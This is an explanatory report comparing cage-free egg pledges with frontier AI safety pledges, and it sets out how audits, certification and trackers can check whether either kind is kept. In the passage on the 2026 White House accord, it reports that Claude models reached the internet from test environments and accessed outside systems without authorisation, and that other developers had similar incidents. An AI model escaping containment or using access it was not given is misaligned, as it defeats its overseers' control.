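# Checking whether cage-free egg pledges and AI safety pledges are kept

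## The two kinds of pledge and why they are compared

A corporate pledge is a company's public promise to do something, often by a given date. Since about 2015, thousands of food companies have pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, have pledged to test those models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in some cases, to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe. Nearly all of these pledges were voluntary. In both fields, campaigners and officials have had to check whether the companies did what they promised.

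Some people who work on AI safety have taken the egg campaigns as a model. They argue that cage-free pledges are worded so that an outsider can check them, while AI safety pledges tend to be too vague for anyone to check.

### Cages, barns and the 2025 deadline

A battery cage is a small wire cage, kept in long rows inside a shed, where a laying hen spends her productive life. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) traces the design to 1931, when a Pennsylvania metalworker named Milton Arndt put 220 birds outdoors and 220 indoors in "batteries" of cages. The caged birds used less energy moving about, so they ate less feed and laid more eggs. A hen in a modern battery cage cannot flap her wings. In a cage-free system, hens move freely inside a barn, which can still be crowded. They may not have outdoor access, so "cage-free" is a weaker standard than "free-range".

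Around 2012 the Humane Society of the United States, a large animal charity, had so little hope of ending cages that it backed a proposed law to move the egg industry to bigger, "enriched" ones. The pork industry feared any farm animal welfare law and defeated it. Campaigners then turned to the companies that buy eggs. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals asked restaurant chains and supermarkets to give up caged eggs, and threatened to expose those that refused. Most consumers already disliked battery cages, so campaigners had to connect that dislike with the eggs a particular company sold.

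Between 2015 and 2018, almost all of the largest American and European retailers and fast food chains made cage-free pledges. Bollard and Buckland put the worldwide total at more than 2,700 companies by mid-2025. The companies insisted that they needed a long time to convert their supply chains, and most chose 2025 as the deadline. A distant deadline was easy to accept, and nobody could say that a company had broken its pledge until that date arrived.

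By June 2025 more than 1,400 companies had fulfilled their cage-free pledges, including McDonald's, Starbucks and Costco. Walmart and Kroger had backed away from theirs. Albertsons and Marriott still published their progress but had quietly removed the pledge to reach 100%. Subway still promised 100% by the end of the year but had shared no update in years. Bollard and Buckland wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of this campaigning, and they openly support it. But they also name the failures, which makes their count of the successes easier to trust.

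### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary pledges at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. Some pledges commit the companies to specific acts, such as publishing a report with every significant new model or offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Others describe little more than an attitude, such as prioritising research on risks to society. Pledges that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time.

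In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional pledge, which is a promise to apply a safeguard, or to stop, if a stated condition is met. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

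The Seoul signatories promised frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. One common concern is that a model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests show that a model is getting close to that capability, the developer promises tighter security and stronger safeguards. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covers twelve companies' frameworks. METR, the research organisation that first proposed the idea of such frameworks, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight.

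Developers write these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from September 2023 to late 2026. In the first, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause or delay, Firstpost reported. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for hacking ability. On 18 November OpenAI published a new framework covering the whole life of a frontier model, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Checking whether a developer kept its word therefore requires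 knowing which version applied at the time.

Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though the developer still decides most of what it contains.

### Terms for checking a promise

A pledge is *verifiable* if someone outside the company could obtain enough evidence to settle whether the company kept it. For example, a visitor can check a supermarket's pledge to stop selling caged eggs by reading the cartons. Bollard and Buckland complain that American supermarkets do not label caged eggs as caged, so the visitor has to notice when the words "cage-free" are missing. Among AI pledges, the White House pledge to publish a report with each significant model is also verifiable, since anyone can look for the report. Some pledges in both fields are harder to check. A hotel guest cannot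 see what kind of eggs went into the scrambled eggs at breakfast. The White House signatories also promised to limit access to their model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, to staff who need it, but an outsider cannot see who has access.

A *binary pledge* is one that, once its terms are defined, has either been kept or not. "100% cage-free by the end of 2025" is binary, so a company that reached 60% did not keep it. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit is binary only once "a safety framework focused on severe risks" is defined. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the promise, listed twelve companies with a framework and six without as of December 2025. Two more companies fit neither group, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether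 either document counts depends on the definition. A binary pledge can also be impossible for outsiders to verify. For example, a pledge to give access to model weights only to people who need it for their jobs is either kept or not, but only the company can check.

A *self-report* is a company's own statement about its conduct that nobody else has checked. Many published figures on cage-free progress are self-reports. For their comparison of European supermarkets, Bollard and Buckland relied on company websites and on EggTrack, a *tracker*, which is an organisation or database that records pledges and rates whether companies have kept them. They counted companies that published nothing as zero. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts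 of the outside participants in its reward programme. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic may well be right, but it set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

An *audit* is an examination of records, sites or systems against a stated standard by someone who is not responsible for them. An auditor might walk through an egg farm's barns and read its flock records, or compare an AI company's internal test results and release decisions with its framework. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, but they did not promise to allow audits.

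*Certification* is a third party's statement that a farm or product meets a written standard, usually after an audit. The best-known American example for eggs is that of United Egg Producers (UEP), a trade group whose guidelines include a standard for cage-free housing. A trade group is a third party to any single farm but hardly to the industry as a whole, so a certificate's value depends on both the standard and the body behind it. In the AI counterpart, an outside body would state that a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities meet a published standard.

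### Where the comparison came from

In August 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, posted *Corporate campaigns work* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on both farm animal welfare and AI risk. Harris (2023) urged AI safety advocates to learn from groups that had changed companies through negotiation and pressure. AI governance then had credible experts and a few small protest groups, and Harris wanted organisations in between, with permanent staff who would apply steady pressure to particular companies. Harris also suggested that AI safety funders pay experienced animal campaigners to help. Harris argued that even a small group could get results, recalling that The Humane League's British branch had won about fifty pledges in its first year with one member of staff, mostly by asking companies that nobody had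 asked before. Harris was working from memory and could not confirm the figure.

The most substantial reply came the next day from Tyler Johnston, who had recently left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore the same idea. He liked the proposal but had two doubts. The first was about cost, because a food company knows roughly how much cage-free eggs will add to its bills, while an AI developer cannot say how much it would lose by falling behind its rivals. The second was about wording. Before a company can promise an external audit, he pointed out, somebody has to specify what the audit involves, who conducts it and which models it covers, and in 2023 nobody had settled any of that.

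Johnston thought companies prefer vague pledges. A food business will readily announce that it is "committed to animal welfare" and will strive to give its animals happy lives. It is much more reluctant to write "We will meet the UEP certified cage-free guidelines", because a concrete promise exposes it to liability. Johnston feared that AI companies' pledges looked more like the vague kind, and cited the White House pledges, then less than a month old, as an example.

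Harris accepted this as a danger for campaigners to watch for, but did not think it made campaigns much less promising. Johnston thought it might, because a campaign would have little to demand if nobody worked out detailed policies. Waiting for the details was also a problem, because good safeguards take time to identify and become harder to impose in the meantime. Ben Stevenson, an animal welfare researcher, added that AI campaigners should look for demands that a company could not meet on paper without also achieving their purpose.

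Johnston later founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI companies to adopt stronger safety policies and cites the cage-free campaigns as its precedent. Its first major target was Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent and had published no safety policy that the campaigners could find. The campaigners asked for one based on tests for dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project later told potential funders that Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers. When the Seoul pledges fell due in February 2025, Johnston published a tracker that graded each company's framework, found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped, and said the frameworks differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

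Johnston's original contrast rests on a campaigner's experience, and it compares one of the most precise pledges a food company might sign with a broad worry about AI pledges. But food companies also make vague promises, and Johnston's own example of vagueness was about farm animals. The White House list also included some acts that anyone could check. The difference may therefore lie more in how a company words a promise than in its industry. Even a precisely worded pledge can't be checked without evidence, and the reliance on companies' own cage-free figures suggests that precise wording doesn't supply it.

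The analogy has another weakness, which concerns how much good a kept pledge does rather than how to check it. A food company that goes cage-free spares its own hens from cages whatever its competitors do, but a careful AI developer may achieve little if a careless rival builds the dangerous model anyway.

It is still unclear how far the evidence supports the contrast between checkable egg pledges and uncheckable AI pledges, and what follows for tracking and enforcing the AI pledges. If the problem is mostly wording, campaigners and governments can fix much of it by asking for better-worded pledges. But if checking a pledge depends on facts that only the developer can see, someone from outside will also have to inspect them.

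## Breaking a pledge into claims that evidence can settle

One sentence in a pledge often contains several promises, and a company can keep some of them while breaking others. Anyone who wants to check a pledge should take the sentence apart before looking for evidence. Eight questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who is making the promise: a parent company, a national branch, a brand, or the franchisees who run its shops?
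2. What does the company promise to do, or what state does it promise to reach?
3. Which products, places or AI models does the promise cover?
4. What standard gives the key words their meaning?
5. By what date must the company deliver?
6. Who decides whether it has delivered?
7. What evidence would show that it has failed?
8. How can the company change the text, and must it tell anyone?

The checker should answer from the company's own text and write "not stated" where the text gives no answer. The checker should not fill a gap by guessing what the company meant, because the company may later say it meant something else. The question of what would count as failure needs the most care. A pledge is not verifiable, however firm its wording, if nobody can describe a finding that would show the company had broken it.

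### A coffee chain's eggs

By 2019 Starbucks had told the public in Europe that it was working with its suppliers toward the goal of becoming "100% cage-free in company-operated stores by 2020". The statement appears in the *2019 European Report* (2019) from EggTrack, a tracker run by the animal welfare charity Compassion in World Farming.

Starbucks made the promise only for the stores it operates itself, which leaves out the many cafés run by licensees. But Starbucks also held one of the charity's Good Egg Awards, and its 2020 pledge under that award did include licence partners. The two pledges had the same date but different scopes, so a caged egg in a licensed café in 2021 would have broken only the award pledge.

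The pledge is also unclear about what Starbucks promised to do. Read literally, it commits the company only to work toward a goal of 100%, which Starbucks could do and still fall short, though most readers would take it as a promise to reach 100%. It does not define "cage-free" or mention liquid eggs and eggs used as ingredients. "By 2020" could mean by the first day of that year or the last. The pledge does not specify who decides whether Starbucks kept it or how the goal can be changed. A delivery of eggs from caged hens to a company-operated store after the deadline would be evidence of failure, but outsiders might never be able to see the delivery note, and farm audits and purchase records only partly solve that problem.

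Starbucks eventually fulfilled its cage-free pledge, by Bollard and Buckland's count. If it hadn't, the pledge's loose wording would have made the failure harder to prove.

Compassion in World Farming's *Building a meaningful cage-free egg policy* offers companies a more specific model, written for an imaginary company. The company promises cage-free shell eggs by 2029 and cage-free egg products and ingredients by 2030. It will report progress every year, and it gives its 2024 starting points, which are 58% cage-free for shell eggs and 34% for products and ingredients. With these figures, an outsider can tell years before the deadlines if the company is falling behind.

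The model pledge, which experienced campaigners wrote as an example, is also ambiguous. The company says it will increase its cage-free supply "by 10-20% annually". If 10% means ten percentage points a year, the cage-free share of products and ingredients would reach 94% in 2030 and miss the target. If it means a tenth of the previous year's share, it would reach only about 60%, a difference of about a third of the eggs.

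### Where "cage-free" needs a definition

"100% cage-free" is a binary pledge only after someone has settled what a cage is and which eggs to count.

Combination systems are the hardest case. These are rows of tiered housing with internal partitions or doors. Hens can move about the barn until the farmer shuts the doors, which leaves them in something very like a cage. Staff from Compassion in World Farming visited several of these systems around 2019 and concluded that farmers may lock hens in for long periods. Producers in the United States and Italy had already invested in them. Carrefour France, Franprix, Chef Express and Aldi Italy responded by ruling out combination systems in their pledges. A company that has promised only "cage-free eggs" can buy from such a barn and claim to have kept its pledge. An inspector can see in one visit whether a barn has doors, but not how often the farmer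 shuts them, so a ban on the equipment is much easier to check than a rule about its use.

A pledge's wording determines whether it allows eggs from enriched cages, which British producers call "colony" cages. These are larger than battery cages, and British law requires them to have nest boxes, litter and perches. They supply just over a fifth of British shell eggs, according to Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. A company that buys these eggs has not gone cage-free, but it could still keep a promise to give up "battery cages". In Britain that promise would add very little, because barren battery cages have been illegal there since 2012.

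Companies also differ in what their pledges cover. In 2019 McDonald's said its European breakfast menu had been cage-free since 2011, except in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, which accounted for about 6% of the whole eggs it used in Europe. Burger King covered shell and liquid eggs at breakfast in Europe but left out frozen egg products. Carrefour in France set a deadline of 2020 for its own-brand eggs and 2025 for other brands. Hilton gave a single progress figure for the United Kingdom and the United States together, so nobody could use it to check the British hotels.

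The unit of counting also matters. The hotel group Accor reported the percentage of its hotels that were entirely cage-free. Suppose nine of a chain's ten hotels are small and serve only cage-free eggs. By this measure, the chain can report 90%, even if the tenth hotel is a resort that cooks half of the chain's eggs. A chain whose ten hotels each buy 95% cage-free eggs would have to report 0%. Both figures would be accurate, but neither would show how many eggs came from caged hens.

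The largest gap is usually between shell eggs and egg products, which include liquid, frozen, dried and pre-cooked egg. The caterer Sodexo UK & Ireland has reached 99% cage-free for shell eggs and 59% for egg products. If it bought equal amounts of each, its overall figure would be 79%. If products made up only a tenth of its eggs, the figure would be 95%. Without the volumes, an outsider cannot tell which is closer. Averages across companies also don't show how many kept their pledges. British businesses in the latest EggTrack report average 97% cage-free, according to Foodservice Footprint, but only 31 of the 49 companies tracked have fully switched in every category of egg.

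In 2019 a shopper could not have assumed that a pledge covered eggs in products or ingredients as well as shell eggs. In that year's European report, 91% of food service companies had pledges covering both, but only 57% of retail groups did. For some companies, the charity could not tell what the pledge covered and wrote "unspecified".

These difficulties are real but small. A company can settle each of them without any new science about hens, by adding a line to its pledge that rules out combination systems, covers all egg products and ingredients, or includes franchises. This supports Johnston's view that a cage-free pledge *can* be precise, though many food companies have not made theirs precise.

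### Pledges that move

A checker also needs to know what the company originally pledged. In May 2017 Grycan, a Polish ice-cream maker, announced on its website that it would stop using eggs from caged hens by 2023. By August 2019 the announcement had disappeared from the site. Compassion in World Farming noticed because it had recorded the date and the wording.

Changes of this kind are common. The latest EggTrack report covers 852 pledges from 602 businesses worldwide. Companies had pushed back the deadlines of 61 pledges and published revised timelines for only 21 of those. Another 29 businesses had kept the pledge but deleted its deadline, and 50 had withdrawn their public pledges entirely, including Spar and Prezzo Restaurants in the UK and Ireland. A pledge without a deadline is hard to check, because the company can always say that it still intends to get there. A tracker that looked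 only at today's websites would miss the withdrawn pledges and overstate the original group's average progress. Trackers can easily guard against this by saving a dated copy of each pledge on the day it appears.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed an agreement on the safety of frontier AI models. It is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for all AI. The agreement is two pages long, and one of the pages is for signatures. Trump posted it on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, hosts a copy.

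Press quotations can contain errors, so it is safer to start from the pledge's own text. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes the companies as promising that their models will not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways", but the word in the accord is "unintended".

The companies agreed to four layers of "controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. Second, an internal team makes sure that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent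 committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

Identifying who made a pledge takes some care. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 White House pledges, did not. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but when the White House announced deadlines in December, it named SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The accord calls for a committee of the board, so it matters whether that means xAI's board or SpaceX's.

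Auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. This is a weaker standard than the word "audit" suggests. If a developer's only control were a weekly search of its logs for the word "virus", an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended as long as the search ran every week. The report would not show whether the model was safe.

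The company's own board committee would be the first to read an unfavourable finding. Duball notes that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly calls the reference to law vague, since it commits nobody to supporting a bill.

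The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each is also to "aim" to hold a meeting, by the same date, of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

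Dates make the pledge much easier to check. Before December nobody could have shown that a signatory was late. But each of the five promises still leaves something open, and the auditor is the best example.

"Hire an external auditor by 31 December" is a binary pledge, kept if a signed contract exists on that date. A company could prove that it had kept the pledge by naming the firm and letting the firm confirm it, but it has not promised to do so publicly. The pledge does not specify which models and safeguards the auditor examines, what standard it applies, when it must finish or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for a two-day review of one safeguard on one model, with a confidential report due in 2028.

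Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint. Two developers could fulfil the same pledge, she argues, through assessments of vastly different rigour, and customers might mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs an auditing firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her point about scope holds because it follows from the pledge's wording. The 2023 pledges to the White House had the same weakness. The companies promised security testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts", and one expert working for a single afternoon could satisfy "in part".

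The promise to announce a roadmap is the easiest of the five for an outsider to check, because announcements are public. The promise to form a team is harder to check, because all of these companies already employ people who work on safety, and renaming a group of them might count as forming a team. "Minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum for all six companies or whatever each considers its own minimum, and outsiders have no right to read the documents in either case. The board review barely counts as a promise. In the White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, each company "will aim to have" the committee meet, so a company could claim to have kept the promise even if its committee never met.

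The wording also changed between September and December. The "independent external auditor or evaluator" became an "external auditor", and its job changed from assessing controls to monitoring "model safety". The requirement that models not access systems in "unintended ways" became a requirement that they not do so in "unexpected ways". The December statement is probably a loose summary, and the companies have not withdrawn the original. Still, the change from "unintended" to "unexpected" could matter. A developer might expect a model to try to break out of a test environment and fail to prevent it, in which case the break-out would be unintended but not unexpected.

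Mascellino writes that before the signing, Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The companies that signed the accord promised controls "to ensure" that models do not gain such access. On a strict reading, one more incident would be a breach, but on a lenient reading the companies promised only to have controls, which sometimes fail. The signatories have not said which reading they accept, and it would be much better to ask them before another incident than after one.

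### Pledges that begin with "if"

When a pledge is conditional, the checker must establish whether the condition was met before checking whether the company applied the promised safeguard. A company that judges the condition itself can avoid a breach by deciding that its model is not dangerous enough to need the safeguard, or by testing too lightly to find out.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a version of the same pledge to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model if the model reaches a specified dangerous capability. Their procedures differed, but in 2025 each company reserved the decision for itself.

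OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reached "High" needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided. A board committee oversaw the process. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had declared a model "High" but could not easily show that it should have.

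In that same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved it to other policies, so a model's persuasiveness could no longer trigger the pledge. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. The framework changed again in November 2026.

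Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body within the company decides whether the argument is good enough for release. The company revised its framework in February 2025 and again that September, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. This covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar risk, from its own list within the previous six months, so the same model could trigger one company's pledge but not the other's.

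At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the final decision. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which it had reserved for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model could do this, but it could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. This was probably the right decision, but it means nobody settled whether the model met the condition.

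About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that went with those safeguards, so that it no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. Someone who compared the release only with the policy in force that day would have missed this change. The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause or delay. Nothing Anthropic does after that can breach the pledge, though one can still criticise the company for withdrawing it.

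California's Senate Bill 53 has made it riskier for large frontier developers to revise their frameworks silently. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law does not stop it from weakening the text.

### Sorting pledges by the evidence they need

Different kinds of promise need different evidence. One dated document may settle whether a company carried out a promised act, because an act happens at a particular time. A promised state is harder to confirm than to refute. A single delivery of caged eggs can show that a company is not 100% cage-free, but showing that it is takes records for every site the pledge covers. A conditional promise requires evidence about both the trigger and the response. A promise of effort is the hardest to check, because a company can try hard and achieve nothing without breaking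 its word. A checker can at best look for acts that a company making a real effort would have carried out.

| Kind of pledge | Example | Evidence that would settle it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | A dated contract, or confirmation from the auditor | The audit's scope, standard, end date and publication |
| Act | Announce a roadmap for safety controls by 31 December 2026 | The published roadmap | How detailed or ambitious it must be |
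| State | Sell only cage-free shell eggs by 2029 | Purchase records for every site, traced to farms that meet a stated standard | Combination systems, franchises and regions |
| State | Have minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027 | The standards themselves, with proof that they are in force | Who sets the minimum |
| Condition | Apply stronger safeguards before release if a model reaches a dangerous capability | Test results, the dated decision on the threshold, and proof that the safeguards were working at release | How much evidence is enough to meet the condition |
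| Effort | Work with suppliers toward 100% cage-free eggs | Supplier contracts, spending and yearly progress figures | How little progress would count as failure |
| Effort | Aim to hold a board committee review by 31 January 2027 | Minutes if the committee met; otherwise, records of an attempt to convene it | Whether a company that never held the meeting has broken its word |

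## Checking a cage-free claim from the farm to the company statement

The evidence for a cage-free claim is strongest in the barn and tends to get weaker with each step away from it. A farmer houses the hens, and a packer buys the eggs and sells them to a restaurant chain, whose managers may never have visited the barn. Someone at the chain's head office then adds up the purchases and publishes the percentage that are cage-free, which a tracker uses to rate the pledge.

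### The barn and its auditor

An auditor who walks into a barn can see whether the hens are in cages. A farmer can't make a caged barn cage-free just for the day of the visit, except in combination systems, where the farmer only has to open or shut some doors. So the value of a farm audit depends heavily on how many farms the auditor visits, and also on who wrote the standard and who pays for the audit.

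United Egg Producers (UEP), whose cage-free guidelines were Johnston's example of a concrete promise, is a cooperative of egg farmers. In an anniversary announcement, United Egg Producers (2026) put its members' share of American egg production at about 95%. A scientific committee, unpaid but convened by the industry, recommends the standards. The cage-free standard dates from 2006. The wider "UEP Certified" programme began in 2002 with standards for conventionally housed hens and now covers more than 90% of American eggs, so a seal without the words "Cage-Free" is no evidence that the hens were out of cages.

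United Egg Producers (2025) also publishes an audit procedure for cage-free pullets, the young hens that will later move into laying barns, separate from the one for laying hens. An outside firm must inspect every cage-free barn on a pullet farm before the farm can supply a certified cage-free producer. After that, the programme aims to pick more than 10% of farms at random each year, and the auditor inspects at least half the barns on each farm picked. If the programme picked exactly 10% each year, a farm would have a 59% chance of going five years without a visit.

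The farm pays the auditing firm directly, and the auditor signs a confidentiality letter. The auditor visits within seven days of giving notice, which lets the farm gather its records and have a manager present. A week's notice would seriously weaken an audit of cleanliness or of how workers handle the birds, but it matters much less for cages, since a farmer can hardly remove the cages from a shed and refit it in a week.

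NSF, a certification company, has a cage-free standard. Its auditors must visit while the birds are there, and they check crowding, ammonia, lighting, perches and nests, as well as veterinary and transport records. If a group of farms applies together, NSF audits 25% of the sites. If one site in a group of 20 still uses cages and NSF picks five sites at random, there is a 75% chance that it misses the one with cages.

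Animal welfare charities run certification schemes too. The best known in the United States is Certified Humane, run by the charity Humane Farm Animal Care. Animal scientists write its standards, and its inspectors visit farms every year. The people who set this standard don't sell eggs, an advantage over UEP's arrangement, though farms still pay fees to take part. The two schemes also overlap. UEP's pullet procedure lists Humane Farm Animal Care as one of its auditing firms, although a later passage lists only three other firms as currently approved.

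Any of these audits is good evidence of whether a particular barn had cages on the day of the visit. A buyer who relies on them still has to show that its eggs came from that barn.

### From the packer to the kitchen

Eggs from caged and cage-free farms look alike and may pass through the same packing plant. NSF therefore audits packers and processors on site and asks them to show that their eggs came from a farm with its own certificate or an equivalent one. If the farm has no certificate, NSF can audit it as part of the packer's application.

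An auditor who has both the farm's and the packer's records can also check whether the farm could have produced as many eggs as the packer sold as cage-free. American hens laid an average of 81.9 eggs per 100 birds a day in January 2026, according to the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*. At that rate, a farm with 100,000 cage-free hens produces about 30 million eggs a year. If that farm is a packer's only cage-free supplier and the packer sells 40 million eggs as cage-free in a year, about 10 million of them came from somewhere else.

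Fraud happens at this stage. In 2010 a British court jailed Keith Owen, who ran an egg business in Worcestershire, for three years after he pleaded guilty to false accounting. He had passed off eggs from caged hens as free-range in a fraud involving about 100 million eggs. A visit to a genuine free-range farm would not have exposed the fraud, because the records connecting eggs to farms were false.

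Inspectors can also check the eggs themselves under ultraviolet light. The surface of a newly laid egg is damp, and the wire floor of a cage can leave faint lines on it that show up under the light. An inspector can check a box of eggs this way without knowing where they came from, but the test needs a shell, so it doesn't work on liquid or dried egg.

Some farms have both caged and cage-free barns, so undercover footage of cages at a supplier's farm refutes a company's claim only if delivery records show that the company bought eggs from the caged barns. UEP's pullet procedure allows for such farms, and its auditors confirm that the caged barns exist but don't audit them.

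British shoppers can do some of the tracing themselves. According to RSPCA Assured, a British welfare certification scheme, every shell egg in a supermarket must be stamped with a code that shows the farming method, the country and the farm. Caterers do not have to pass this information on to their customers, and the code is lost once a processor breaks the egg.

Inspectors usually don't visit the kitchens where the eggs are used. NSF offers hotels and restaurants a "Made With" certificate for dishes that contain compliant eggs, but it exempts them from site visits. They submit recipes, labels and a list of egg suppliers, and NSF reviews their records remotely. A hotel could buy from a certified packer all year except for two weeks in December, when the packer runs short and the chef buys caged eggs from a wholesaler. The hotel's list of suppliers would still be genuine, and the packer would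 truthfully confirm every delivery it made. Only the hotel's full purchase ledger would show the caged eggs, and an auditor would have to know to ask for all of it.

Confirmation from a supplier has the same limit. A supplier can confirm what it sold to a company but not what the company bought from others, so verifying a "100%" claim requires seeing all the company's purchases.

### The company's percentage

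Companies calculate the cage-free figures they publish in different ways, and some of these methods make their progress look better than it is. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, lists the figures several international companies reported for different regions. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its cage-free pledge in 2025, compared with 0% in Greater China. Marriott instead reported the share of its egg spending that went on cage-free eggs, which was 90.84% at the American hotels it manages and 59.13% at those it manages in Greater China.

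Cage-free eggs usually cost more, so the cage-free share of a company's egg spending overstates the cage-free share of the eggs it buys. If they cost 50% more than caged eggs, Marriott's 59% of spending in Greater China would be 49% of its eggs there, and its 91% in the United States would be 87%. The error is largest for companies that are about halfway to buying only cage-free eggs. For its EggTrack tracker, Compassion in World Farming asks companies for percentages by volume, which avoids the problem.

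A global average can also hide a region where little has changed. Unilever reported that all its eggs in Europe and North America were cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, for 2023, was 7%. By early November 2026, none of the ten companies in the press release had confirmed meeting its pledge in Asia. The campaigners chose those ten to embarrass them, so they are not a fair sample of companies with pledges, but the figures come from the companies themselves.

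A company's report about itself is most believable when it reflects badly on the company. Puratos, which supplies ingredients to bakeries, pledged in 2020 to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by the end of 2025. British Baker reports that the company reached 35% and described its progress as "slower than expected". A company has little reason to invent such a low figure. It would benefit from reporting 100% even if that were false, so a report of 100% needs more evidence, but often no evidence is given.

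### How trackers decide

The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal groups, marks each pledge in its Chicken Watch database as Fulfilled, Reporting or Not Reporting. According to *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a nonprofit that studies animal advocacy, campaigners treat a cage-free pledge as fulfilled once the company publicly announces that all its eggs now come from cage-free farms. They confirm this by reading the company's website or reports, asking a supplier, using a third-party audit, or some combination of these.

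A "Fulfilled" rating may mean that an auditor traced the eggs back to the barn, or only that the company published a statement about them. Anyone relying on the rating for an important decision should find out which.

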